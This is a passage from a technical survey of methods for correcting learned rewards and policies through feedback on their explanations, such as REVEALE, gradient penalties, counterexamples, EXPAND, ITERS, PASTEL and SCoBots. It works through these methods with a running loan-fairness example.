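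A single network gives the operator only one explanation per state, so the program needs another source of alternatives. *REVEALE* (2023), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, describes such a source. The program keeps the explanations that the operator has rejected for each test state and has the operator rank two of them. It can also alter old explanations to make new ones.

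### How much one answer can settle

For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues also analyse how quickly feedback rules out reward functions. They define *reward ambiguity* as the size of the set of reward functions still consistent with the evidence, measured as a count if the set is finite and a volume if weights vary continuously. The proofs assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, that every answer is correct, and that the operator and the program measure similarity the same way.

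Their Proposition 2 is that a single full correction of a gradient explanation removes all ambiguity. This follows directly from the definitions. In the linear case, the gradient is the list of the reward function's weights, so an operator who can supply the correct gradient could have written down the reward function at the start.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found the same shortcut for testing a robot without correcting it. A person who can ask the robot for its reward weights needs only one question, though they describe this case as mainly of theoretical interest. They also note that different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a robot passes their test if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's. REVEALE is stricter and can reject a reward whose weights look wrong even if no decision would change,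 which an operator who cares about the agent's reasons would want.

Proposition 3 concerns rankings, which are easier to give. To reduce ambiguity by x% on average, it is enough to rank

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

randomly generated pairs of gradient explanations. Each ranking cuts the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and discards one side. If every cut removes half of what is left, four rankings remove more than 90% and seven remove more than 99%. The halving comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, who derived it for rankings of trajectories. Mahmud and colleagues caution that real gradient explanations may not be random vectors.

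Even with random pairs, the formula is too optimistic when there are few features. It is based on how many comparisons would rule out an average wrong reward, but a reward close to the right one is much harder to rule out. With two features, the possible weight directions form a circle, and each random ranking rules out the half on one side of a line through the centre. The remaining directions lie between the nearest lines on either side of the true direction. After k rankings, they cover on average 1/(k + 1) of the circle. Seven rankings therefore leave an eighth of the directions on average, while the formula predicts less than a hundredth.

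Proposition 4 covers saliency maps. A full correction gives the program the size of each weight but not its sign, so up to 2ᵈ reward functions remain possible, where d is the number of weights, or up to 1,024 for a lending agent with ten inputs. Asking about more applicants doesn't help, because a linear reward has the same saliency map for all of them. Only the ranked trajectories can determine the signs, and they can't do so for a feature that never varies separately in the training data.

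### Five simulated tests

The experiments used five small simulated domains, each with a gap or a false pattern in its training data.

- **WaterWorld** is a grid in which the agent should avoid water. The water is always in the same cells during training but scattered in the tests, so the agent may learn to avoid those cells instead.
- **DogWalk** is the driving example, in which dogs appear in training only alongside people.
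- **LavaLand** contains lava that never appears in training.
- **AVNav** is a route-planning problem in which roads with good mobile reception also tend to have bad accident records.
- **CoinRush** has coins and enemies whose colours are fixed in training but can change in the tests.

The first three have linear rewards, while AVNav and CoinRush use a four-layer neural network. Mahmud and colleagues repeated every experiment with 60 random seeds and generated a new dataset for each. The baseline learned from ranked trajectories without critiques of explanations. When they raised the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048, the baseline stopped improving after 128 in the linear domains and after 1,024 in the others, because more data from the same source contained nothing about the new situations.

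Accuracy with critiques levelled off at 64 rankings of explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural ones, so the main experiments used those numbers. The distance between explanations was based on the angle between them (cosine similarity) in the linear domains and was L2 in the others. The table gives the average reward agents earned in the test environments. Higher is better, and the last column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

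| Domain | Trajectories only | With ranked gradients | With ranked LIME | With ranked saliency maps | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

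Ranked gradients beat the baseline in every environment. They reached the optimum in WaterWorld and LavaLand, came within 0.01 of it in DogWalk, and closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the optimum in AVNav.

In AVNav, LIME did worse with rankings than with full corrections (−5.07 against −4.29). Mahmud and colleagues suggest this is because LIME draws on many neighbouring states, so an error in interpreting a ranking can spread to all of them.

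Saliency maps made the DogWalk car perform much worse than no feedback did. Full corrections with the exact saliency map gave the same −15.6, so the operator's answers were not at fault. The map shows that dogs matter a lot but not whether hitting one is good or bad, and the learner can't work this out from the training data because no dog ever appears alone. With a small weight on dogs, the car might have driven much as before. The learner probably gave them a large weight with the wrong sign, so that the learned reward favored not stopping, but the published results don't include the learned weights.

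In WaterWorld, where explanations needed to show which feature mattered but not the direction of its effect, saliency maps did as well as gradients. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from how accurately the learned rewards predict rankings that each of the three kinds of explanation improves on the baseline. The behaviour of the DogWalk policy is a clear exception.

A high average reward can also hide failures. With ranked gradients or LIME, the DogWalk car's average reward was almost perfect, but 11% of the time it still encountered the situations it should have avoided.

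The workshop version also reported harm from saliency maps in DogWalk, with −13.5 against −6.10 for the baseline. In CoinRush, the baseline earned 33.30 out of a possible 35.00 in the workshop version but nothing in the conference version. Ranked LIME feedback earned slightly less than the baseline in the workshop version, at 32.00. The two papers describe the coins and enemies somewhat differently, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on how the false pattern enters the data.

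### A simulated operator

Neither paper describes any human participants, and the volume of feedback also suggests that a program generated it. With three kinds of explanation, 60 seeds and 64 or 256 rankings per run, the experiments used about 127,000 rankings across the five domains, not counting any full corrections.

A simulated operator that knows the true reward can compute the correct explanation and pick whichever alternative is closer to it. In the linear domains, it tells the learner which of two lists of weights is closer to the correct list. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a known answer from accurate feedback about it, but not whether people can give such feedback. None of the five domains has a fairness goal.

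The strict constraints are especially vulnerable to human error. A single wrong ranking permanently rules out the intended reward, because the intended reward is by definition closer to the explanation the operator should have preferred. If an operator ranks correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 rankings are correct in only about 4% of runs. At 99% accuracy, they are all correct in 53% of runs. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, people wrongly dismissed a relevant concept about a fifth of the time, although they were answering a different question.

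A consistent operator can still mislead the program by judging similarity differently from the way the program does. Suppose the intended weights on income and postcode are (1, 0), and the agent offers explanations of (0.3, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.5). An officer who looks at proportions will prefer the first, since postcode counts for only a sixth as much as income. But the L2 distance from the intended weights is 0.70 for the first and 0.54 for the second. A program that applies the strict constraint with L2 would therefore eliminate the intended reward, even though the officer's answer was sensible.

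The soft rule tolerates mistakes better because later answers can outweigh them. It still assumes that people's choices follow distance, and someone has to choose α without knowing how reliable the operator is. In their later framework paper, Mahmud and colleagues list as future work both explanations in ordinary language and formal guarantees under different assumptions about the critic's accuracy.

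### Later work on neighbouring problems

REVEALE simulates the step in which someone ranks or corrects an explanation of a reward. The closest later studies involve people in other parts of reward learning, but not in this step. The most similar is the study of the robot that asks for help with neglected features, because its learner also infers a linear reward and has to model how people respond to an explanation.

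Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by comparing how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it varies across simulated demonstrations made with and without regard to it. High variation suggests that the person is neglecting the feature. The program then names the feature, collects new demonstrations, and treats them as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about everything else.

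In their 12-participant study with a real robot arm, the learned reward improved only after the explanation, by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after participants watched the robot act.

But without the special weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the gain thus came from giving the program information about what people had been told to concentrate on. For REVEALE, this suggests that the model of how operators answer may matter as much as the explanations they see.

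The study's setup also favored the explanation, which always named the right feature. People often picked the wrong one after only watching the robot. Even so, the explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

REVEALE assumes a single intended reward, which is a problem when loan officers disagree. Blair et al. (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a separate reward for each person. A language model leads the user through a dialogue in which they criticise an agent's behaviour, though not its reasons, and work out what they want. A second language model then uses the dialogue to score new trajectories for that user. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue.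 Two officers could then keep their opposing views on postcode rather than have them averaged, but the bank would still have to decide whose reward to use.

Other recent work uses explanations to correct learned rewards without asking an operator about them. He and colleagues use their trained explainer to look for biases in a reward model and then to reduce them. Liu and colleagues unlearn training comparisons whose feature differences, suitably averaged, resemble the features of the bad answer. This can help when the training data taught the model something wrong. It wouldn't help the lending agent, because its records lack an applicant whose income and postcode predict different decisions, and they contain no misleading comparison to remove.

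## Training on marks that say which features should matter

Marking a feature such as postcode as irrelevant is far less work for an operator than writing out the full list of weights for REVEALE. Training can then either penalize the model whenever its output responds to that feature or add examples in which the feature varies while the right answer stays the same. Researchers developed both methods on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and take no actions, and later applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

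### A penalty on the marked feature

The standard penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They train a classifier to minimise

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

For a lender, n runs over the applicants in the records, k over the possible answers (approve and deny) and j over the input features. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to answer k. The first sum is small when the model assigns high probability to the right answers.

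In the second sum, Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j as irrelevant for applicant n, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∂/∂xₙⱼ stands for the gradient with respect to that feature. Squaring the gradient penalises sensitivity in either direction. The third sum is commonly used to keep the model's parameters θᵢ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third sums count.

With two possible answers, the gradient in the second sum is (1 − 2p)w, where p is the probability of approval and w is the feature's weight in the score that determines p. If the weight on postcode is 1 and an applicant's chance of approval is 0.8, the gradient is −0.6, and its square adds 0.36λ₁ to the loss. If training cuts the weight to one sixth and the chance of approval stays at 0.8, the gradient becomes −0.1 and the penalty falls to 0.01λ₁. With λ₁ = 1000, the value Ross and colleagues used in most experiments,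 the penalty falls from 360 to 10.

Under the same formula, an applicant with a 50% chance of approval adds no penalty, however much postcode affects the decision. An officer who marked only borderline cases would therefore correct very little.

The penalty can decide between rules that fit the lending records equally well. Where income and postcode wealth coincide, the income rule and the postcode rule have the same first sum. The third sum is lower when the weight is split evenly between the two features (½² + ½² = 0.5, against 1 for either rule alone), which favours a rule that still uses postcode. Marking postcode penalises every rule that uses it, and moving the weight to income doesn't reduce accuracy on the records.

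Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two sums are about equal. Developers usually choose such a setting by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those records contain the same coincidence, a model using the wrong rule would lose no accuracy on them. In the tests by Ross and colleagues, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a value that was far too large reduced the model to guessing.

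Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary neural network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the patches marked as irrelevant, it matched the 96% it achieves on digits without patches. The researchers had added the patches themselves, so they knew exactly what to mark.

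Marking every example may be unnecessary. In one experiment, either of two rules could classify a set of small coloured images. Switching the network from one rule to the other required marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some marked images.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

In Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the marks are part of a conversation. Their *explanatory interactive learning* starts from a classifier that picks an example and asks a person for its label. The classifier also shows its own prediction and an explanation, and the person's response depends on which of three cases applies:

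- **Right for the right reasons.** The person has nothing to correct.
- **Wrong for the wrong reasons.** The person supplies the correct label. The method assumes that the explanation is wrong too, but doesn't ask the person to correct it.
- **Right for the wrong reasons.** The person marks the parts of the explanation that should not have counted.

Labels alone would miss the third case, just as outcome feedback would. The scheme has no place for a wrong decision with acceptable reasons.

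Teso and Kersting use the marks by copying the example, changing the marked feature and keeping the label. They call the copies counterexamples. Suppose the lender approves an applicant whose income and postcode wealth are both 0.8, and the officer marks postcode. The program might add copies with postcode wealth of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, all labelled "approve". With a cut-off of 0.6, the postcode rule gets the first two copies wrong and the evenly mixed rule gets the first wrong, while the income rule gets all three right.

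If two copies differ only in postcode, a linear classifier gives them the same score only when its weight on postcode is zero. Training on the copies therefore pushes that weight toward zero, as the gradient penalty does. The copies also work for models without usable gradients, such as decision trees, but making c copies for each of m marked features adds cm examples to the dataset.

Teso and Kersting let the program pick new values at random, use chosen alternatives, or copy values from other examples with the same label. The last option would fail on the lending records because every approved applicant has a wealthy postcode. Copying a postcode from another approved applicant would just substitute one wealthy postcode for another, so the postcode rule would still fit.

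Their main test used 70,000 images of clothing with the same kind of misleading corner patch. A program stood in for the annotator and always marked the patch correctly. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, report these accuracies:

| Correction | Training images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 48% |
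| 1 copy per image | 93% | 82% |
| 3 copies per image | 92% | 85% |
| 5 copies per image | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

Training accuracy fell because the patch did predict the label in the training data. Anyone who tested the model only on similar data would have concluded that the corrections had made it worse.

Schramowski and colleagues also applied the idea to the scientific problem of detecting a leaf disease in sugar beet. A neural network given hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, was 99% accurate, but its explanations showed that it recognised diseased samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers penalised the network for sensitivity to the background in all images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to 95%. When they replaced the background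 in the test images with an average colour, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%. With a different colour, the gap was much smaller (87% against 81%).

The biologist gave a real judgement, but it was a single general rule, which the researchers turned into marks. Both papers also include a study, one with 17 students and the other with 106 online participants, in which people watched a scripted classifier learn and said whether they trusted it. Of the students, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 65% when the explanations became correct and 12% when they stayed wrong. People evidently care whether a classifier's reasons are wrong, but no participant in either study corrected a wrong reason.

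Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods for training on the marks, including one that rewards a classifier for using the right region instead of penalising it for using the wrong one. The table gives test accuracy for three of the methods. ISIC19 is a set of skin images, and no version of it without the misleading regions was available.

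| Method | Digits with patches | Clothing with patches | ISIC19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Reward for the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| No patches in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

The penalty and the copies did about equally well. Rewarding the right region failed on the clothing images, which makes sense because a classifier can use the garment and the patch together. None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin images.

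Friedrich and colleagues also scored how much each model's explanations focused on the wrong region. On the digits, the gradient penalty cut this score from 23.1% to zero when they measured it with gradients, the kind of explanation the penalty trained on. When they measured it with LIME, the score fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%. An operator who checks a correction with the same kind of explanation that guided it may therefore overestimate how well the correction worked.

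### From classifiers to agents

Unlike a classifier, which has a correct label for each example, an agent has only rewards, which may arrive many steps after the action that earned them. A method for agents therefore needs something other than a label to hold fixed while the irrelevant features change.

In EXPAND, a method from *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a trainer watches recordings of an agent playing a video game, labels its actions good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the screen that mattered. The program then makes copies of the screen with everything outside the boxes blurred to different degrees, and applies the same label to those copies.

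The agent chooses actions by their Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the trainer calls an action good, the loss is the gap between its Q-value and the highest one. For example, if braking has a Q-value of 4 and accelerating has a Q-value of 6, calling braking good gives a loss of 2. If the trainer calls the highest-valued action bad, the loss pushes that action's Q-value a set margin below the next best action's. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, penalises any change in Q-values between the original and blurred screens. The agent also keeps learning from the game's own reward.

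The tests covered a simple taxi game and four Atari games. In the main experiments, a program gave the feedback, taking verdicts from an already trained agent and boxes from hand-written rules. EXPAND reached near-optimal play in the taxi game and Pong with 35% less experience than methods that used only verdicts, but it did no better than verdicts alone in Montezuma's Revenge. Blurring whole screens without regard to the boxes didn't help.

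Guan and colleagues then used human trainers on one game, the car race Enduro. Software outlined the cars and lanes, so the trainers mostly had to deselect what was irrelevant. In at most 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 verdicts with boxes, compared with 2,405 when they gave only verdicts. The agents trained with boxes learned significantly better. Each method had only three runs, but this is direct evidence that people can supply such marks with little extra effort.

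In these experiments the trainer's goal matched the game's reward, so the marks only made learning faster. Fairness is different because the reward may favour behaviour the operator objects to. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method designed for feedback that contradicts the reward.

ITERS trains an agent for a while and shows the operator ten of its highest-scoring trajectories. The operator marks a stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the objection by pointing to a feature, pointing to the actions, or writing a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". The program then makes 10,000 variations on the stretch, keeping whatever the explanation names and randomising the rest. A neural network, R_s, learns from them to predict how often the operator has marked behaviour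 of this kind. In the next round, the agent receives

r = R_env + λR_s

R_env is the original reward. R_s is a penalty that depends on the last few states and actions and grows with each round in which the operator repeats the objection.

In one test, an agent drove on a four-lane highway. Its reward covered speed and collisions but not lane changes, so it changed lanes freely. A simulated operator marked every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes and gave the car's sideways position as the reason. Suppose the original reward for a step is 0.9. With λ = 2, a step of weaving would earn 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 after the operator had marked it in one round, and −3.1 after a second. At this λ, the agent ended up changing lanes about as often as an agent trained on the intended reward. With λ at 0.5 or 1, it still changed lanes more often than that after 50 rounds.

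The highway task took an average of 123 marked stretches. A grid puzzle, in which the faulty reward did not penalize turning on the spot, took three, and a stock-ordering task took about four. The agents in the puzzle and the stock-ordering task came to perform about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. All the feedback was simulated, and the simulated operators always gave the right reason.

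That last condition matters for the highway because the program randomises everything except sideways position, including the other cars. The network therefore learns that weaving is bad whatever the traffic is doing, even when the agent swerves to avoid a crash. A human driver might give "too many lane changes" as the reason without meaning to rule out such swerves.

The third method works on preferences. In Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, the operator chooses between two short trajectories and marks the time steps that decided the choice. A reward model learns from the choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way, and its training loss has two further parts:

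L = L_preference + α₁L_annotation + α₂L_structural

L_annotation compares the operator's marks with how strongly the predicted reward responds to small changes in each time step. L_structural favours explanations that depend on few time steps, because people usually mark only a few. The weights α₁ and α₂ were 0.25 and 0.23.

Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots that learn to walk, run or hop, with 700 comparisons and ten runs each. A program chose between trajectories using the true reward, and marked the important features using an attribution method applied to an already trained agent. When the program made no errors, robots trained with marks learned faster on average in all three tasks than those trained without them, but the difference was conclusive only for the hopper, and the method without marks eventually caught up. The marks also helped significantly in several other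 tests where the program imitated common human errors.

Karalus limits the marks to time steps because people may not understand an agent's individual inputs. This is a drawback for a bank, because an officer could mark the round in which the lender turned away a whole district but could not mark postcode as the reason.

### Marking the agent's own reasons

In these three methods, the people or programs explain their own judgement, but the agent gives them no reasons to evaluate. An EXPAND trainer who draws a box around the car ahead doesn't find out whether the agent had ignored it. Karalus's method comes closest to rationale feedback because it calculates an explanation of the reward model, but it doesn't show that explanation to the operator.

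To close the gap, the program would have to show what influenced the agent's choice, let the operator strike out what should not count, and train on those corrections. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early email sorter, EluciDebug, that worked this way. Users saw which words marked a message as work or personal and could change the words' weights directly. The sorter was simple enough that the weights it displayed were the ones it used. A neural network has no such list of feature weights to edit, so corrections have to be made by adding a penalty or extra examples to its training.

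For a lending agent with Q-values, the program could explain the difference D = Q(s, approve) − Q(s, deny), since the agent approves whenever D is positive. If the officer struck out postcode, training would add λ₁(∂D/∂postcode)² to the loss. This penalty is less strict than EXPAND's second loss, which penalises a change in any Q-value. If postcode predicts how many people will apply next month, it may raise both Q-values equally, and the officer has no reason to object to that because it favours neither decision.

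Extra examples need more care with an agent than with a classifier. If the officer accepts an approval but rejects the reason for it, the program can make copies of the applicant with different postcodes and keep "approve" as the right action, but it can't keep the recorded repayment, because nobody knows whether an applicant from another postcode would have repaid. EXPAND avoids this problem by using its blurred screens only in the losses based on the trainer's feedback, not to learn from the game's reward.

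There is some evidence that directly correcting an agent's explanation is difficult. Guan and colleagues also trained agents with a loss that compared the agent's attention map with the boxes, much as researchers had done with classifiers. These agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Guan and colleagues think this was probably because matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward, and they note that deep reinforcement learning is less stable than training a classifier.

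Correcting the reward model, as Karalus and REVEALE do, avoids some of this instability, but it doesn't fully control the policy. Even if the reward for a loan doesn't depend on postcode, the policy can use postcode to predict who will repay. An officer who objects to that would have to see and correct an explanation of the policy.

### When the marked feature carries real information

All these methods assume that the operator knows which features are irrelevant. The decoy patches were designed to be irrelevant, but a loan officer cannot be sure which features are and may wrongly dismiss a relevant one, as some people did in the robot study by Peng and colleagues.

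Suppose half of a bank's mortgage applicants live on a flood plain, and the bank knows this only from their postcodes. Their chance of repaying is 85%, compared with 95% for otherwise identical applicants on higher ground. On a loan of 10,000 at 10% interest, the bank loses 650 on average by lending on the flood plain and gains 450 by lending elsewhere. An agent that uses postcode approves only the applicants on higher ground. If the officer marks postcode as irrelevant, the agent has to treat everyone as having a 90% chance of repaying. The bank would then lose 100 on the average loan, so the agent denies every applicant. Marking postcode as irrelevant therefore reduces the bank's profit and denies loans to reliable borrowers, without helping anyone on the flood plain.

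Ross and colleagues chose a gradient penalty over removing the feature because people's marks may be imprecise. But the penalty only reduces the feature's influence. If the best weight on postcode is 0.5 and the error rises by the squared distance from it, a penalty of λw² leaves a weight of 0.5/(1 + λ), which is 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 9. The agent then uses flood risk less than it should and postcode more than the officer wanted.

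Ross and colleagues found that penalising a valid feature could lower accuracy on their coloured images. In one class, the four corners had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Either rule was enough to classify every image. When they penalised the corners, accuracy was lower until the network had enough examples to learn the other rule. They suggest that this rule is harder to learn because three different colours can occur in 24 ways, while matching corners can occur in only four.

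A feature can be worth keeping even if it contains no information beyond what the other features provide. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* with a small example, adapted here to lending. An applicant's true score is twice the sum of income, savings and rent history. Postcode wealth is income plus twice savings minus twice rent history, so it adds no new information. The only applicant in the records has an income of 1 and values of 0 for savings and rent history, so their postcode wealth is 1 and their true score is 2.

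Training prefers small weights. Without postcode, the model has to put a weight of 2 on income. With postcode, it can put 1 on each, which has a smaller sum of squares. Both models fit the record perfectly but treat new applicants differently:

| New applicant | True score | Model with postcode | Model without postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 1, savings 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Income 1, rent history 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

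Removing postcode helps the applicant with a rent history and harms the one with savings, because the model had no data on either feature and postcode happened to be a better guide to savings than to rent history. An officer who knows only that postcode does not cause repayment can't predict whom a mark will harm.

Removing one doubtful feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose the single record has a value of 1 for income, postcode and branch, and a score of 2. The smallest weights that fit are ⅔ on each. Without postcode, they are 1 on income and 1 on branch, so the agent relies more on the branch where someone applied, which may be just as bad a reason as postcode. Khani and Liang found the same effect in photographs of celebrities, where a classifier that could no longer use hair colour became more sensitive to earrings. Using a training method that draws on additional unlabelled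 data, they removed a feature and kept about the same average accuracy.

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. When Schramowski and colleagues stopped a classifier from recognising horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, probably because it lost a shortcut. If the accuracy of a lender's model fell by the same amount after someone marked postcode as a feature to ignore, the model could have lost a shortcut or a real sign of risk. To find out which, the lender would need loan outcomes for applicants whose postcodes predict a different level of risk from their other features.

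Aₙⱼ has a separate entry for every applicant, so an officer can at least mark postcode for personal loans and leave it unmarked for mortgages. A better solution for the flood plain would be to give the agent flood risk as a separate input, so that it no longer has to infer the risk from postcode.

An officer who doesn't know what to mark could compare alternative models instead. Ross and colleagues train one model, have a program mark the features it was most sensitive to, train a second model with a penalty for relying on those features, and repeat. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons. On the digits with patches, the second model ignored the patch, though no person had marked it. The method might fail on the lending records. If the first model relies equally on income and postcode, the program marks both, and the next model is trained to avoid both.

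## Choosing and correcting policies that people can read

Penalties and extra examples change a neural network's reasons only indirectly, so an officer who has marked postcode as irrelevant still has to check whether the agent stopped using it. This is easier to check when the policy is a short decision tree, because the tree that makes the decisions is also the explanation. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019) trains such a tree by reinforcement learning, partly for users who want to keep adjusting a policy after training. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues instead convert a trained agent into a compact tree program, and they edit such programs to correct agents that had learned the wrong goal in Atari games.

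Suppose the lending tree reads "if postcode wealth is below 0.5, deny; otherwise, approve if income is at least 0.4". An officer who objects to postcode can delete the first test, and the agent will then approve everyone with an income of at least 0.4. The officer does not have to choose a penalty weight, and postcode cannot keep a small influence. But the agent learned the 0.4 cut-off only from applicants in richer districts, so that cut-off may be wrong for everyone else. Retraining the agent without the deleted test would be safer.

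### Choosing between whole trees

The operator has to know what is wrong with a tree to edit it. Choosing the better of two trees is easier, and it is all that PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning) requires. Milani and colleagues built PASTEL for preferences over whole policies. Fairness is one reason to compare whole trees. Size is another, because a limit of 20 leaves can't be divided into separate limits for each part of the tree.

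The program first trains an agent in the ordinary way, then makes a varied set of trees that imitate it. It describes each tree with a list of numbers, f, and assumes that the operator values a tree at a weighted sum of those numbers. In the earlier loan example, the company gave approvals a weight of 0.3 and fairness a weight of 0.8, so it valued policy B, with f = (0.5, 0.8), above policy A, with f = (0.7, 0.5).

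PASTEL has to discover these weights from the operator's choices. Suppose it starts with a guess of 0.5 for each. It then values A at 0.60 and B at 0.65, and gives B a probability p of 51% of being the operator's choice. If the operator does choose B, the program updates its weights θ as follows:

θ_new = θ + α(1 − p)(f_B − f_A)

The step size α sets how far one answer can move the weights. Here f_B − f_A is (−0.2, 0.3), so with α = 1 the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.65. A choice to which the program had assigned a low probability would have moved them further.

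A is better on approvals and B on fairness, so the choice shows how the operator weighs the two. A policy at (0.4, 0.5) would be no better than A on either measure, and PASTEL drops such policies before choosing a pair to show. It also keeps three estimates of the weights, and picks the pair whose two possible answers would move those estimates in the most different directions.

After each answer, an evolutionary algorithm creates new trees for each of the three estimates. It selects trees that score well under the estimate, swaps branches between them and makes random changes, such as replacing a test or reducing a whole branch to a single action. One of these changes might remove the postcode test from a tree that otherwise makes good loan decisions. The best new trees join the set the program uses for its next question. At the end, the program recommends a tree based on a vote across the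 three estimates.

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL in two simple environments. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in PotholeWorld it changes lanes to avoid potholes. The simulated operators had 35 sets of weights, covering every way to divide a total weight of 1 among four features in steps of 0.25. They answered 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld.

The researchers scored the recommended tree by its value to the simulated operator, on a scale from 0 to 1 that runs from the worst to the best tree their algorithm could find. PASTEL beat both of its rivals in both environments. One rival, VIPER, ignored preferences and picked the tree with the highest reward. The other kept a current favourite and repeatedly compared it with a random challenger. Milani and colleagues also removed parts of PASTEL to see which ones mattered:

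| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then breeding | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| Clearly worse trees not dropped | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random choice of pairs | 0.971 | 0.988 |

Breeding new trees made the largest difference in CartPole. In PotholeWorld, breeding only after all the questions had been asked was worse than not breeding. Milani and colleagues think this is because the first trees were poor, so comparing them gave a worse estimate of the weights. That estimate was still good enough for choosing among the existing trees. Breeding probably did harm because it searches for trees that score well under the estimate, including those that do so only because the estimate is wrong. The elaborate method of choosing questions made little difference.

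PASTEL also stayed ahead when the researchers varied β, which sets how closely the operator's choices follow values. They call β = 10 easy and β = 50 hard, but in their formula a higher β makes the operator more consistent, so this test may show little about unreliable operators.

Fairness appears only in the illustration. The features in the experiments were reward, tree depth, number of leaves, and whether the tree used a particular input (in CartPole) or action (in PotholeWorld).

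The feature for using an input is the closest to rationale feedback. On the lending records, the income rule and the postcode rule approve the same people, so approval rate and fairness can't separate them. A third feature, equal to 1 if the tree tests postcode and 0 otherwise, would separate them, and a few choices could teach the program to give it a negative weight. But somebody has to think of that feature before the questions begin. PASTEL shows the operator its estimated weight for each feature, so an operator who cares about postcode could at least notice that it isn't on the list.

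### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

A tree is readable only if its tests refer to things people recognise. A lender's inputs already have names, but an agent that plays a video game receives pixels, and a test on the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to people. A *concept bottleneck* makes the agent convert its input into named concepts and decide from those alone. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind, called SCoBots, for nine Atari games.

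A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions based on these values. Finally, a program converts the network into a decision tree, which plays the game.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The SCoBot played well, but its tree showed that it was comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. The researchers then found that the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have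 been the more reliable signal.

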